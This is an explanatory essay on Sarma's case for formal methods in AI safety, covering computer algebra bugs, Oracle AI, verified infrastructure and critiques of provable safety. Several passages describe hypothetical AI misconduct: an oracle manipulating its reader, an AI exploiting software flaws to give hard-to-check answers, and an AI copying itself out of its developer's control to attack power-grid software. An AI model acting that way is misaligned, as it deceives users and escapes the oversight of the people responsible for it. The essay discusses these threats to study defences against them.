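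Perturbation tests can be too easy as well. In most of the six tests in OpenWorm's standard set, the change should make movement worse, so a fragile model that broke down after any change would pass many of them. Another proposed test removes the neurons that sense gentle touch and checks that the worm stops responding to it. A model with no sensory feedback would pass because it never responded in the first place, so developers would first need to show that the intact model reacts to touch. They can learn more from injuries that leave a function intact. The pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, kept pumping after biologists used a laser to kill neurons in it. If a simulated pharynx stopped after the same injury, the model would have a fault that developers could miss if they compared it only with healthy worms.

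## Why did Sarma argue for formal methods in AI safety?

In 2017, much of the literature on AI safety concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. Sarma and Hay shared its central worry that a *superintelligence* (an AI far more capable than people) could do great harm if its designers gave it the wrong goals. But they agreed with those who warned against imprecise speculation. They therefore looked, in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, for problems that researchers could already work on and that might still matter once such an AI existed. They chose to work on connecting theorem provers to computer algebra systems, which calculate symbolic results such as integrals. They described several projects in this area as "shovel-ready" and suggested which ones would suit an undergraduate thesis.

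### Oracles for mathematics

Some safety researchers had proposed building an *Oracle AI*, a superintelligence that only answers questions. It might be safer than an AI that acts on its own, because it could affect the world only through the person who read its answers. It could also help people design safe AIs that do act on their own. But it might manipulate its reader. Sarma and Hay quote a warning from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world".

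A system that answers questions can also be one part of a larger AI. Sarma and Hay call such a part a *domain-specific oracle*. They argue that computer algebra systems are primitive oracles for mathematics, since a user types in an integral and gets back a formula. They also considered IBM's Watson, which won *Jeopardy!*, and Wolfram Alpha, which answers questions from curated data, but thought these systems were poor subjects for rigorous analysis because their designs had so little in common.

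They then predicted that computer algebra would grow more powerful over the following decades instead of giving way to machine learning, so future AIs might well rely on it. They doubted that the consumer question-answering systems of 2017 would last as components. This forecast was about half right. Watson's design did not last, but the general AI systems that followed it also answer questions in ordinary language. Theorem provers have become important to these systems because they can check a language model's proofs.

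If an AI relies on computer algebra, a software flaw that hardly matters to a physics student could become dangerous. An early error could spread through a long engineering calculation and be hard to trace. A superintelligent AI might exploit the flaw, for example by giving its user answers that are hard to check. Sarma and Hay concluded that making computer algebra reliable is practical safety work.

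### An integral that goes wrong

One of their examples is the standard rule for integrating a power of x:

∫ xⁿ dx = xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

With n = 2 this correctly gives x³/3. With n = −1 it divides by zero, although the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm, ln x, for positive x. A user who sets n to −1 before integrating therefore gets ln x, while one who sets it afterwards gets a division by zero, even though the order shouldn't matter. Specialists call this the *specialization problem*.

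Sarma and Hay also show a computer algebra system giving a wrong answer without warning because it simplifies a fraction before solving an equation. This kind of error is harder to notice than a division by zero. For example, cancelling a factor in (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 leaves x − 1 = 0, so the system reports the solution x = 1. But at x = 1 the original fraction is 0/0, which has no value, so the equation has no solution.

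Theorem provers avoid such mistakes because they check every step, but in 2017 they were weak at routine algebra. Sarma and Hay reproduce a proof that needed both kinds of software, the prover Isabelle and the algebra system Maple. It shows that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle organised the proof by induction, which means proving the first case and then showing that each case leads to the next. At n = 5 the two sides are equal. For the next step, suppose x⁵ ≤ 5ˣ for some x of at least 5. Maple expanded the left side of the following case:

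(x + 1)⁵ = x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 10x³ + 10x² + 5x + 1

Because x is at least 5, the term 5x⁴ is at most x⁵, and the later terms are smaller still. The sum is less than 2.5x⁵, which is at most 2.5 × 5ˣ and therefore less than 5ˣ⁺¹.

If Isabelle accepts Maple's expansion without checking it, though, the proof is only as reliable as Maple. Cezary Kaliszyk and Freek Wiedijk solved this problem in HOLCAS by building the computer algebra inside a theorem prover, which proves each simplification correct. In such a system, the rule for integrating xⁿ would be a theorem with the condition that n is not −1, and the software would have to prove that condition before applying the rule.

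Rebuilding existing computer algebra systems would mean redoing hundreds of person-years of work. Sarma and Hay suggested finding out which algorithms people use most and estimating the work needed to rebuild those. They also proposed proof checkers for combined systems, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For instance, a prover can check an integral by differentiating the result. Differentiating xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)xⁿ/(n + 1), and the prover can cancel n + 1 only given an assumption or proof that it is not zero, so the check reveals the missing condition.

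All this would make mathematical software better, but it is less clear how much safer it would make an AI. An AI could mislead its user by stating a falsehood directly, even if the computer algebra software had no bugs. Reliable algebra software would help users who ran it separately to check the AI's claims. It would also help researchers prove things about the AI's design, because one unproved step of algebra would leave a gap in the proof. Sarma and Hay mention the use in proofs. They call their argument about superintelligence "highly schematic" and do not claim that reliable components would be enough to control one.

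In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that people would soon use an AI that only answers questions as an agent. Somebody would ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot, then run the commands and ask again. This objection matters less for an oracle that returns only integrals, but it weakens the case for Oracle AI, which motivated Sarma and Hay.

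### Advice for hospitals and laboratories

By 2021 Sarma was recommending formal methods for software that already existed. The workshop at the Broad Institute gave beginners two days of practice with the theorem provers Coq and Z3, followed by a day of talks. Sarma wrote *Formal Methods for the Informal Engineer* with James Koppel, Gregory Malecha, Patrick Schultz, Eric Drexler, Ramana Kumar, Cody Roux and Philip Zucker, who had helped to organise the workshop or led its tutorials. They made five recommendations to people in charge of software projects:

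1. Investigate formal methods for current and future work.
2. Bring the project up to the highest standards of ordinary software engineering before considering formal methods.
3. Introduce verification gradually, beginning with a formal specification.
4. Build on components that others have already verified, such as compilers and file systems.
5. Consider placing experts in formal methods inside software teams.

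They had in mind patient records, programs that process large amounts of genomic data, medical devices and automated laboratories. AI was one reason for urgency, because they expected biology and medicine to produce many AI systems that people's safety would depend on, though they did not mention superintelligence.

In their second recommendation, Sarma and his co-authors warn that formal methods cannot fix haphazard development, and that poor-quality software is one of the main obstacles to using them. Suppose a team proves that one version of an infusion pump's program never exceeds the prescribed dose. If the team keeps poor records and cannot tell which version each pump is running, a nurse cannot use the proof to determine whether her pump is safe.

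The third recommendation makes formal methods worthwhile even for teams that never prove anything. Suppose a hospital wants to merge two databases of patients, and an engineer writes that every patient in either database must appear exactly once in the result, with the same blood group as before. The engineer soon realizes that the databases may disagree about someone's blood group, in which case no program can meet the specification. This reveals a fault in the plan before anyone has written code. Sarma and his co-authors say that writing specifications is especially good at exposing faults in a system's overall design. They offer no measurements of their own. A specification can also still be too weak, as in the case of the sorting function that always returned an empty list.

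### Did the worm lead to the theorem provers?

The OpenWorm testing paper and the workshop recommendations both start from specifications and treat reliability as partly a matter of culture. Sarma's experience with the worm may have led him to formal methods, but the only documented connection is that he and Hay cite the testing paper in their 2017 paper.

Sarma and Hay cite the testing paper while discussing how far to trust a proof that depends on computer algebra. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had published an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Sarma and Hay proposed a much cruder method, in which experts would list the known weaknesses of each algebra algorithm and use them to roughly rate any result that relied on it. They compared these ratings to unit testing, and Garrabrant's algorithm to formal verification. They wrote that unit testing is "theoretically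 trivial, yet quite powerful", rather like an automated checklist. The testing paper, one of five works they cite there, had made the same comparison with checklists.

Sarma had therefore brought an idea from OpenWorm into his work on AI safety, but it supported informal checks. Sarma and Hay would trust a result more if two independently built systems agreed on it. If each system were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But this approach also has some of the weaknesses of testing. Two systems that used the textbook rule for integrating xⁿ would agree and both be wrong at n = −1.

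*Formal Methods for the Informal Engineer* does not cite the testing paper among its twenty references. Neither it nor the 2017 paper presents OpenWorm as the reason for Sarma's interest in proofs.

Two of Sarma's other papers contain proposals for AI safety that don't depend on theorem provers. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2019), Sarma, Adam Safron and Hay proposed realistic simulations of simple animals, including *C. elegans*, as platforms for research on AI. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, the same three researchers argued that scientists should replicate the main findings about human values before anyone uses them to design an AI's goals.

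OpenWorm's experience would have been an odd argument for proofs, since the project was short of data. Sarma more likely had a general interest in reliable software and applied it in both fields, though a shared outlook is weak evidence about whether either line of work led to the other. He has remained interested in formal methods, and in 2026 he surveyed experts on the subject with Rachel Steratore, Sunny Bhatt and Geoffrey Irving.

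### Who will write the proofs?

The oldest objection to formal verification is the amount of work it takes. Sarma and Hay conceded in 2017 that proving software correct often takes more work than writing it, and that industry mostly reserved proofs for hardware and exceptional cases. The usual example is the seL4 kernel, which has nineteen lines of proof for each line of code. Later successes include a project to verify a router for a next-generation internet. But *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a study of practitioners in industry and universities, found that few companies had adopted formal verification.

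This objection is now much weaker, because a proof's length no longer makes it impractical. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, describes a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, roughly nine times the length of the main seL4 proofs. Length is a poor measure of value, though, since a machine may use a thousand lines to prove something a person would prove in fifty.

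The lack of proofs also becomes more serious as AI makes code easier to produce. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) observes in its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to check it has not kept up. ARIA is funding research on AI-assisted verification to try to close this gap. One of its calls for proposals is based on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in Donaldson, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026).

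HOLCAS uses the same principle, with computer algebra in place of the language model. But someone still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one, and if an AI wrote the theorem too, people again have to trust the AI.

### Proving what?

In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of the formal methods company Galois distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Long proofs used to be very expensive. Specifying safe behaviour for an AI is difficult, and more computing power won't necessarily produce a specification.

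A developer who wants to prove that a chatbot never helps anyone make a biological weapon must first define "helps". A paragraph about growing bacteria might be useless to an expert, valuable to a determined beginner and necessary to a medical student. To distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, the specification would have to describe human society, including who reads the answers and what they do next. That would be harder than precisely describing one small worm, which OpenWorm could not do.

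Some researchers nevertheless hope for proofs of this kind. David Dalrymple and colleagues have described a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of safety and a proof that the AI will meet the specification in that model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson compares it with the models that structural engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge can bear. Guaranteed Safe AI is meant to provide much stronger guarantees about a much less predictable world, and Dickson doubts that anyone can model the world well enough to justify those guarantees.

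In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who argues for provably safe AI, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He conceded that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects people to face much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems to become much more mathematically sophisticated. Both changes would be good reasons to attempt more proofs, but the definition of harm would still be missing.

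Many advocates now choose questions that engineers can state exactly. Donaldson is working on Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for the servers that run language models. One danger is that a customer's private query could leak to someone else whose query is running on the same chip. A simple specification against this might say that, for any query a from one customer and any two queries b and b′ from another,

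answer(a, b) = answer(a, b′)

where "answer" means the first customer's answer. In other words, nothing the second customer types can change what the first one sees. Even this needs care. Language models choose words partly at random, so the equation has to hold the random choices fixed. The chips may also round numbers differently depending on how many queries they process together, so an ordinary server could fail the test without leaking anything useful. And the equation leaves out timing, although a slow reply might reveal that another customer had sent a long query. These are hard engineering decisions, but they don't require a theory of human behaviour.

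*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and recommends it largely for such infrastructure. It says proofs could secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components but not remove every risk.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* concedes that secure servers and power grids are worth having with or without advanced AI, so securing them might hardly seem like AI safety. But it argues that superintelligence would justify more protection. Verifying every program that controls a power grid may be wasteful if the threat is human hackers. It would make more sense if an AI had copied itself out of its developer's control and could search those programs for bugs far faster than people can.

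This is the better case for formal methods in AI safety, because it doesn't depend on a definition of good behaviour. But it leaves much of the original problem unsolved. A perfectly verified server would deliver a model's dangerous advice as reliably and privately as its good advice. The manipulative oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described could influence a reader who believed it even if its software had no bugs. Hatfield-Dodds accepts verification as an important part of a wider set of safety methods, but warns against overstating how much it can solve.
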